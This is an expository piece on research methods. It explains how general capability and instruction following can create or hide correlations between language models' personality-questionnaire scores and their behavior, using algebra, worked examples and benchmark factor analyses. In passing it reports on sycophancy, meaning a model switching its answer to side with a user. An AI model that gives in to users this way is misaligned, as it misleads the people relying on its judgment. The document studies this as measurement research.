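# General capability and instruction following as confounds when personality questionnaires are used to predict language model behavior

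## Why a correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior can mislead

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and researchers now give such questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use a model's answers to score it on traits such as agreeableness, then test whether the scores predict what the model does in separate tasks. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places this work in a wider field that applies psychological measurement to models. The approach is appealing because a questionnaire takes minutes to run and, if its scores predict behavior, could show in advance whether a model tends to flatter its users or take risks.

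The usual test is to correlate questionnaire scores with behavior across a set of models. This correlation is hard to interpret because the models differ in much more than personality. They also differ in general capability, which affects how well a model does across many unrelated benchmarks (standard test sets), and in instruction following, which is how accurately a model follows the instructions in a prompt. Either difference can affect both the questionnaire answers and the behavior, which can make the two correlate even if no trait connects them, or fail to correlate even if one does.

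### From questionnaire to correlation

A trait questionnaire is a set of statements that a model rates as descriptions of itself. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote one about habits typical of chatbots. Each prompt contained one statement, a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a request to reply with only a number in a fixed format. A model that answers 4 to "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" gets 4 points toward verbosity. Agreeing with other statements, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", indicates less verbosity, so Contreras subtracted those answers from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. This guards against models that agree with everything. A model that answers 5 to both statements scores a 5 and a 1,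 which average to the midpoint. Contreras gave every statement to every model 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the results.

Questionnaires borrowed from human psychology work much the same way. The most common ones measure the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), often with statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who".

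A behavior score is a number that summarizes what a model does in a task. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. The model first answers yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma again, with a remark from the user saying that they would choose the opposite and consider it more ethical. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model switches to the user's side. In a gambling game, their score was the number of cards, out of 32 face-down, that a model chose to turn over. Contreras used people's ratings of the models' replies to everyday requests.

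With two numbers per model, a researcher can plot each model as a dot and compute the Pearson correlation r, which runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely the dots follow a straight line. The sample size is the number of models. Contreras collected about 258,000 questionnaire answers but had only 25 data points, because asking the same model a question again only makes the position of its dot more precise. The effective sample is even smaller, as Contreras points out, because several of the models came from the same developer and shared training data and methods.

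With 25 independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would produce one that large in only 1 of 20 studies if the two scores were unrelated. If similarities within model families meant that the 25 models carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the threshold would rise to about 0.51. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors in people rarely exceed 0.20. A study of 25 models will usually fail to detect a correlation of that size, and the correlations it detects will tend to be ones that would be surprisingly strong in people.

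The argument above concerns correlations between models, which bear on questions such as which of several models is the most empathetic. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) treats as a separate question whether a model's answers predict its own behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues also compute within-model correlations, using about 54 matched runs of each model under varied settings. Differences in capability between models cannot produce a within-model correlation, because the model stays the same.

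The models in a set may also have gone through different amounts of training. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training uses human-written examples or human feedback to adapt a base model to follow instructions and be helpful, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Nearly all public chatbots are instruction-tuned. A base model continues a text and does not reliably answer requests, so Han and colleagues ended its questionnaire prompts with "My rating is" to make a number the natural continuation. They found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than the base models they came from. A scatter plot that mixed both kinds would therefore tend to show a correlation between agreeableness scores and anything else that instruction tuning changes.

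### Confounds, mediators and moderators

Training stage in that scatter plot is a confound, a third variable that affects both measures and can produce, hide or reverse a correlation between them. General capability may be another. A capable model may identify which answers suit a well-behaved assistant and rate itself as agreeable. It may also reason its way to an answer and stick to it when a user objects. Capability would then affect both the self-rating and the behavior, even though neither affects the other.

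Third variables can also play other roles, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, distinguishes by how each variable relates to the supposed cause and its outcome. A mediator is a step on the causal path between them. Suppose post-training has made a model accommodating, which leads it to give high priority to what the user seems to want, and this priority makes it switch its answer. If the priority is held constant, the correlation between the trait and switching will shrink or vanish, just as it would with a confound, even though the trait did cause the switching by raising that priority.

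If the relation between two variables shrinks, grows or changes sign when a third variable is added to the analysis, that does not show that the third variable is a confound. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* makes this point with examples from British voting. Identifying a confound requires an argument about what causes what. For general capability, that argument is fairly easy to make, since few people would suppose that an agreeable disposition makes a model better at mathematics. Instruction following is harder, because being accommodating may partly consist in doing what prompts ask. If it does, a researcher who adjusts for instruction following removes some of the trait along with the confounding.

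A moderator changes how strongly two other variables are related. As *Anxiety, Affect, Self-Esteem, and Stress* explains, it need not cause either variable, and it is not a step in the causal sequence. For example, if a model cannot use a five-point scale consistently, its self-ratings are close to noise and predict almost nothing, whereas the same questionnaire might predict well among models that can use the scale. Size may have moderated one of the relations that Han and colleagues estimated. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy among six small instruction-tuned models (a coefficient of −10.46) but with more among six large ones (+6.61). Both estimates were significant, yet the coefficient for all twelve models together was 0.91 and indistinguishable from zero. This pattern could still be due to chance, because each group had only six models and the study tested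 many such pairs.

### How capability alone can produce a correlation

How large a correlation can a confound create? The algebra is short. Call self-reported agreeableness A, sycophancy S and capability C, and put all three on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that capability correlates 0.7 with agreeableness and −0.6 with sycophancy. Each score then splits into a part that capability predicts and a remainder:

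A = 0.7 × C + u

S = −0.6 × C + v

The remainder u is everything in a model's self-rated agreeableness that has nothing to do with capability, and v is the same for sycophancy. On a standard scale the correlation between two variables is simply the average of their product. Multiplying out A × S gives four terms. The two that pair C with a remainder average to zero, because the remainders are by construction unrelated to C, and the average of C × C is 1. That leaves:

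r(A,S) = 0.7 × (−0.6) + average of (u × v) = −0.42 + average of (u × v)

If agreeableness and sycophancy have only capability in common, the remainders are also unrelated to each other and the last term is zero. The correlation is then −0.42, the product of the two capability correlations, even though there is no direct link between what the models report and what they do.

With 25 models, a correlation of −0.42 is just beyond the significance threshold of 0.40, so allowing for sampling error, a little more than half of studies would report a significant result. The correlation is real across these models, but it arises because stronger models score higher on agreeableness and lower on conformity, so it would be a mistake to read a trait into it. Researchers could easily make that mistake, because psychologists expect agreeable people to conform more, and a negative correlation would therefore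 look like a discovery. They might, for example, attribute it to trained self-presentation.

The product rule also implies that capability is a minor concern when either correlation is small. The product is never larger in magnitude than the smaller of the two correlations, and it shrinks quickly as they fall. Two capability correlations of 0.3 create a correlation of only 0.09, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The product reaches 0.40 only if both are about 0.63, or if one is higher to make up for the other being lower. A study that reports both capability correlations therefore lets readers calculate how large a correlation capability could create.

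The figures 0.7 and −0.6 are invented, but correlations of about that size do occur. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.68 between release date and a behavioral factor for writing as if together with the reader, with words like "we" and "please". Newer models write this way less, which the paper attributes to recent post-training that rewards terse, plan-driven work. Release date is only loosely related to capability, but the product rule applies to any shared cause. If newer models also rated themselves as more agreeable, with a correlation of 0.6, release date alone would produce a correlation of about −0.41 between self-reported agreeableness and this way of writing.

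Contreras applies a version of the same rule to a trait called responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Each model had three scores for the trait: its self-report, ratings by people, and ratings by other language models acting as judges. Self-report correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings, which correlated 0.59 with the human ratings. If a single common factor explained all three scores, self-report and human ratings should correlate at least as strongly as the product of those two correlations, which Contreras gives as 0.32. The product is a minimum because the judges' ratings capture the common factor imperfectly, which makes the product too small, just as an imperfect capability score understates confounding. The observed correlation was 0.18, below that minimum, but the confidence interval for the shortfall included zero, so 25 models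 were too few to rule out a single factor.

### How capability can hide a real link

The same mechanism can make a real relation disappear. Four imaginary models are enough to show it:

| Model | Capability | Self-reported agreeableness (1–5) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | low | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | high | 4 | 30% |
| 4 | high | 5 | 50% |

Across all four models, the correlation between self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy is exactly zero. But among models of equal capability, each additional point of agreeableness goes with 20 percentage points more sycophancy. The more capable models report more agreeableness and give in less often, which cancels out this relation when the groups are combined. A researcher who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the questionnaire is worthless, even though it predicts these models' sycophancy perfectly once their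 capability is known.

As in the earlier example, capability correlates 0.7 with agreeableness and −0.6 with sycophancy, but this time the study finds a raw correlation of zero between agreeableness and sycophancy. The raw correlation equals −0.42 plus the average of u × v, so that average must be +0.42. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two remainders turns it into a correlation. Those standard deviations are smaller than 1 because capability has already accounted for part of each score. They are √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71, for agreeableness and √(1 − 0.36), or 0.80, for sycophancy. The result is 0.42 / (0.71 × 0.80), or about +0.74. This is the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing from each variable the part that capability predicts, and it is very strong even though the raw correlation is zero.

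A partial correlation cannot exceed 1, so with these two capability correlations the raw correlation cannot exceed about +0.15, however strongly self-report and behavior are related among equally capable models. This limit is below the 0.20 that Kocielnik and colleagues treat as the usual ceiling in humans. Researchers would report that self-reports fail to predict behavior, as several studies of language models have done, and the raw correlation would support that conclusion.

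Opposing influences that cancel out are a familiar problem in other fields. *Environmental and neurodevelopmental contributors to youth mental illness* describes the equivalent for causal pathways, where one variable affects another through several routes whose opposing effects leave no significant overall association.

Still, masking should not be used to explain every null result. It occurs only when the product of capability's effects on the two scores has the opposite sign to the real relation, and the correlation falls to zero only if that product is also the same size as the real relation. This can easily happen for one trait and one task. But if a study finds correlations near zero across many traits and tasks, masking would require a separate coincidence for each, and the simpler explanation is that most of the links are weak. Even so, a raw correlation, whether significant or null,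 cannot settle whether a trait is related to behavior until someone has measured how capability relates to both scores.

### The same problem in job applicants

Personnel psychologists have considered a shared cause of this kind in job applicants. Applicants shade their answers to personality questionnaires, but this barely reduces how well the questionnaires predict job performance. One proposed explanation is the "ability to identify criteria", which is the term Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011) use in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* for how accurately a person perceives the criteria they are being evaluated on. On this account, people who can tell what a test measures give better answers on it, and the same ability helps them at work, where managers rarely spell out what they want.

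Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012), in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context*, tested this on 149 recent or soon-to-be graduates in a two-day simulated selection process for a management trainee position. The participants filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and worked through group discussions, a presentation, an organizing task and 24 short workplace scenarios, while trained observers rated their planning, leadership and cooperation. Nobody told the participants about these three dimensions. After the exercises, they wrote down what they thought the observers had been assessing, and the researchers scored each participant's ability to identify criteria by how well these guesses matched the real dimensions.

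The questionnaire answers had a common slant toward the "ideal employee", strongest on statements about hard work and composure. The ability to identify criteria predicted this slant with a coefficient of 0.54 and predicted performance with 0.39. With the ability in the statistical model, the direct path from slant to performance was 0.03, in effect nothing. When the researchers deleted the two paths from the ability, the slant seemed to predict performance after all, at 0.29. The product rule gives 0.54 × 0.39, or 0.21, which is most of that figure. (The agreement can only be rough, since the model contained other variables as well.)

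This result is interesting, but the performance ratings and the ability score came from the same exercises, which may have inflated the relation between them. The researchers also never tested whether participants could tell what the questionnaire was measuring, and they measured performance on simulated tasks rather than in a job. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* criticizes the usual way of measuring this ability in interviews because the score depends partly on the judgment of human raters, who decide how well a guess fits.

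Evidence from other designs makes the explanation more credible. Kleinmann and colleagues report a study in which candidates' ability to work out the assessment criteria correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of their job performance. Results from an assessment center (a day or so of observed exercises) correlated 0.21 with job performance, but this correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the ability. The same review also describes an experiment with two assessment centers. When candidates did not know the criteria, their results in the two centers correlated 0.62. When the organizers announced the criteria of the first one, so that nobody had to work them out, the correlation dropped to 0.34, as the explanation predicts. This experiment is more telling because the researchers intervened on the supposed shared cause instead of adjusting for it afterward.

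An employer may not mind this, because a questionnaire that picks out perceptive applicants picks out good performers, whatever trait it is named after. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as a measure of conscientiousness and expects it to distinguish between two equally perceptive people. The same problem arises when researchers test language models. If a questionnaire predicts behavior only because its scores reflect capability, it can still rank a mixed set of weak and strong models, but a benchmark average would rank them at least as well, and the questionnaire would not help distinguish between equally capable models.

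In the trainee study, general mental ability added nothing to the prediction of the slant once the model included the ability to identify criteria, so intelligence was not the shared cause. Kleinmann and colleagues put the correlation between the two abilities at 0.20 to 0.30, so intelligence scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in how well people identify criteria. Adjusting only for intelligence would have left nearly all of the confound in place.

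## What general capability means in benchmark data

Adjusting for general capability requires a score for it, but no single test measures it. Researchers estimate it from correlations between models' scores on many benchmarks, but these correlations don't establish whether a single ability causes them.

### Extracting a general factor

The raw material is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, the researcher first standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On a benchmark with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a model that gets 70% receives a score of +1. The researcher then correlates every pair of columns across the models. Suppose three benchmarks give these correlations:

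| | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. Charles Spearman observed it in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, caused it.

Principal component analysis combines the three columns into one weighted sum, using the weights that make the sum vary most across models, provided their squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.58 for coding and 0.55 for knowledge. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics, half a standard deviation above in coding and average in knowledge gets 0.60 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.89. The variance of this sum across models, known as its eigenvalue, is 2.28. Each standardized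 benchmark has a variance of 1, so the sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 2.28 / 3, or 76%, of the total variance. This share would be 33% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

Factor analysis assumes instead that each score has one part due to a common factor and another specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the benchmarks have only this factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The correlation of −0.42 between agreeableness and sycophancy was calculated earlier by the same rule. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce the table exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65%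 on average.

The same table yields 76% or 65%, depending on the method, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, including errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by the wording of its prompts.

Either method can extract more than one dimension, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Most of the studies below use parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would typically produce.

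### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first factor analysis of language models. It covered 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (plain next-word prediction). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could still underlie them. The statistical model fit poorly (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum), which is unsurprising with almost as many tasks as models.

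The sample included both base and instruction-tuned models, which had different profiles. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor but −0.50 with language modeling, so a single capability score would hide part of what tuning changes. Two tasks meant to measure social bias and truthfulness loaded at about 1 on the reasoning factor, and the models ranked much the same on them as on mathematics problems.

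Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample, starting with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removing near-copies until 591 remained. All correlations among their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73. They had expected four groups of abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that structure gave no usable solution. A structure with a general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fit acceptably. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in human test batteries. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nine of the 12 tests were parts of a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated their figure.

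A single factor still appears when the benchmarks are harder and more varied. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and multi-step work with tools. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

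One of the ten benchmarks, IFBench, tests instruction following. Its loading on the general factor was 0.86, so that factor accounts for about 74% of the variance in IFBench scores between models. This makes the two suspected confounds, general capability and instruction following, hard to separate. Adjusting for general capability leaves only about a quarter of the variance in IFBench scores, and some of that is noise.

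Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, and accuracy on these correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a general factor derived from one set of benchmarks may not predict performance on a different kind of test.

### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G"

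Part of the factor's strength comes from mixing old and new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks. Across those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed a linear trend in release date from each benchmark, it accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. Release date therefore explains only part of the general factor. Models that score above the trend for their release date in mathematics tend to do so in coding as well.

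The "fall" in the title refers to the component's share of the variance, which shrank while the models kept improving. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as developers moved from simply scaling up similar models to building ones that reason at length before answering. That may be right, but the samples are too small to establish it, and Krakauer found no significant second component by parallel analysis in any group large enough to test. Saturation could also contribute, because once most models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise and its correlations with other benchmarks shrink.

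For questionnaire studies, the effect of release date matters more than the possible decline. Models from several generations usually differ more in capability than models released around the same time, so capability can confound the results more.

### Ability, scale or shared training

A strong general factor does not show that models have one general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it, which psychologists have argued over for a century. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Language models' benchmark scores may also correlate because the models learn from much of the same internet text, and because developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and optimize it for well-known benchmarks.

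Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This analysis produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion.

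The thesis's own comparisons do not support that conclusion well. The new model added parameter count, but it also replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns introduced the curve but left out parameter count, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same result. So the curve split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. In a separate check, Kearns removed the part of each task score that size predicts, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is therefore part of what the tasks have in common, but most of the correlation remains after removing it.

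In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject the idea of a hidden "intelligence" behind the scores. They propose evaluating models by generality, defined as expected performance across the full range of tasks, and argue that assuming a latent property adds nothing to what can be observed. As evidence, they show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many treat as an intelligence test, follow a different pattern from people's preferences between chatbot answers. This is a good reason not to rely on one set of puzzles, but a weaker objection to a factor extracted from many benchmarks.

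The disagreement also makes little practical difference. A researcher persuaded by Dhar and colleagues would average a model's scores over many tasks, and that average is almost the same as the first principal component when the component's weights are nearly equal. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46.

A confound does not have to be a single ability, so questionnaire studies don't need to resolve most of this dispute. The cause still affects how well an adjustment works. Suppose newer training data makes models better at benchmarks and also contains more examples of chatbots describing themselves. Adjusting for a benchmark score would then remove the effect of those examples only to the extent that the score correlates with how many of them a model was trained on.

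### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis in its basic form needs a complete table, which is why Krakauer's sample shrank from 39 models to 19. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. They determine the score to expect:

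expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability on the index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

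Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. The units are arbitrary, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses only benchmark scores, not model size, training compute or release date. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how capable it is.

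The formula assumes a single dimension without testing for one. Epoch AI justifies this assumption on the grounds that benchmarks mostly agree on how to rank models. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

The formula also determines the spacing of the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. Because a Pearson correlation depends on these distances, researchers who use the index can check their results with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

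### What one score leaves out

Removing the first component leaves remainders that describe each model's relative strengths. In Krakauer's data, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks' remainders were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, though Krakauer reads it as a trade-off in which gains in one skill come at the expense of another. When the component's weights are nearly equal, a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so a high one forces others down. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

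*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same question in the data behind Epoch AI's index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. Epoch AI named the second component after Anthropic's Claude models. One reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* loosely describe this component as being good at code and bad at everything else. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* assigns each model four abilities instead of one.

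If a developer's models share a recognizable benchmark profile, they probably also share post-training that shapes how they describe themselves and how they behave. Two models with the same index value can still differ in benchmark profile, post-training, self-description and behavior, so adjusting for general capability in a questionnaire study does not remove the developer's influence.

### Choosing a capability score

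Many widely used chatbots are closed models, whose developers do not release the models themselves and often keep their size secret. This limits which capability scores a study can use:

| Capability score | Main weakness | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Ignores training data and post-training | Rarely |
| Training compute | Ignores data quality and most effects of post-training | Sometimes, less often for recent models |
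| One benchmark | Mixes general capability with one skill, and saturates | Usually |
| Average of several benchmarks | Needs the same benchmarks for every model | Usually |
| First component or latent factor | Needs many models for stable weights | Usually |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Assumes one dimension | Yes, with enough benchmark results |

Krakauer could record a parameter count for only 13 of 39 models. Even where the count is known, it is a poor substitute for capability. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, it correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so adjusting for it would account for only 29% of the variance in general capability. A base model and its instruction-tuned version also have the same count.

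Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, also reflects how long the training lasted. But some developers get more capability out of the same compute than others. Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues that therefore gives each model family its own relation between compute and capability. Data on compute are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a comment by Epoch AI under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

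A single benchmark can measure general capability well for a while. Across the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed, GPQA Diamond had a loading of 0.94 on the general factor and shared 89% of its variance with it. However, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate the best models. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, which raises its score on that benchmark without making it more capable.

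Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors, so a composite is usually the better choice. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, uses the first principal component as its composite. In a questionnaire study with 25 models, weights estimated from the sample would be unstable, and a plain average of standardized scores would work about as well. If the models lack a common set of benchmarks, the Epoch index is the most practical option, although Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that it can give highly specialized models low values even when they are strong in their own field.

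Researchers should use a capability score that describes the model as they tested it. Epoch AI lists separate entries for different reasoning settings, such as GPT-5 mini at medium effort, and a score obtained at high effort may overstate the capability of a model that answered a questionnaire with little or no reasoning. Researchers should also check which benchmarks a composite score contains. If it includes IFBench, adjusting for the composite removes some instruction following along with general capability, and researchers can no longer examine the two separately.

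## How scale and instruction tuning change questionnaire answers

By the product rule, capability creates a correlation between self-report and behavior only if it correlates with both. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on the self-report side by giving the same questionnaires to models of very different sizes, before and after instruction tuning. To describe itself coherently, a model has to return a valid answer, notice when agreeing with a statement indicates less of a trait, and answer related statements consistently. A capable model may also recognize the test and pick the answers that look best. Size and instruction tuning affect some of these skills much more than others.

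### Valid answers in the required format

Instruction-tuned models almost always give usable answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five of them, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions with only "yes" or "no", and 99.4% of about 153,000 replies contained only one of those words. Base models are less reliable, but researchers can score them without using written answers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023; revised journal version 2025) calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt and recorded the most probable one.

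Restricting a model to valid options makes every answer valid, but not necessarily meaningful. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports results from a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire given to 56 instruction-tuned models, with the open ones restricted in this way. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Two had only about 1 billion parameters, but one had 30 billion.

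Missing answers often reflect reluctance rather than inability. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) got no usable number for 7% of answers under a neutral prompt, compared with 3% when they asked the same models to answer as a typical human in the same format. Dropping models with missing answers can therefore remove those that decline to describe feelings, which may include very capable ones.

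### Statements that point in opposite directions

Questionnaires mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reverse-worded ones such as "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues use this to split a model's answers into a trait and a response bias, a tendency toward one end of the scale whatever the statement is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, with trait level T and bias b, the average answers should be:

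forward-worded statements: T + b

reverse-worded statements: 6 − T + b

A model with a trait level of T = 4 and a bias of b = 0.5 averages 4.5 on the forward statements and 2.5 on the reverse ones. Adding half the difference between these averages to the midpoint of 3 recovers the trait level of 4. Subtracting 3 from the mean of the two averages recovers the bias of 0.5.

The trait moves a respondent's average answers to forward-worded and reverse-worded statements in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. The two averages should therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For the Big Five, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 language models. Under this statistical model, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the combined variance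 of trait and bias, where r is the correlation. That comes to 81–90% in the language models and 9–16% in people. Trouble with negation does not explain the result, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers kept only reverse-worded statements without a "not".

These percentages describe the raw answers, and the effect on the final trait score depends on the questionnaire. Reverse-scoring subtracts an answer from 6, which turns the reverse average into T − b. If a share p of the statements is reverse-worded, the score is:

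(1 − p) × (T + b) + p × (T − b) = T + (1 − 2p) × b

The bias enters the score in full if no statements are reverse-worded and cancels if half of them are. In the questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used, 27 of the 60 neuroticism statements are reverse-worded, so a bias of one full point moves the score by only 0.1. Based on their variance estimates, bias would then account for about 5% of the differences between models in that score. The "artifact" in their title is therefore a serious problem for one-sided questionnaires but a small one for balanced questionnaires. However, even a balanced questionnaire cannot recover a very weak trait signal, and most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint.

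Greater capability, as measured by model size, is only weakly associated with less of this bias. Across 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between log size and the magnitude of the bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Parameter count is a poor measure of general capability, so a better measure might show a stronger relation.

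Braun tested agreement more directly, with 3,394 English questions about legal texts. One version asked whether the model agreed with a statement (for example, that a clause is valid), and another asked whether it disagreed. Braun concluded that models tend to answer "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. The counts do not support this well, because Braun compared the number of "no" answers in each version with how often the model picked the second option in a neutral version, even though answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" is equivalent to picking the first option.

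A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two versions of each question. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" 2,279 times to the first version and 2,004 times to the second, a total of 4,283, so it must have said "yes" to both versions of at least 889 questions (26%). The same calculation gives at least 20% for Mistral Small 24B, 28% for Gemma 2 27B and 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's total was 3,335, about one "yes" per question. So four of the five models leaned toward "yes", and among these four, larger models did no better. Classifying legal texts is a different task from self-description, but an unusual personality cannot explain contradictory classifications.

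### Consistency across statements

Psychologists usually summarize consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k statements:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of their total)

If answers to the statements rise and fall together, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. Take three statements that each have a variance of 1. If they are uncorrelated, their total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If each pair correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Psychologists commonly treat 0.7 as adequate. Alpha is negative if the answers tend to cancel out. Kocielnik and colleagues note that researchers must reverse-score statements keyed in the opposite direction before computing alpha, or it will be artificially low.

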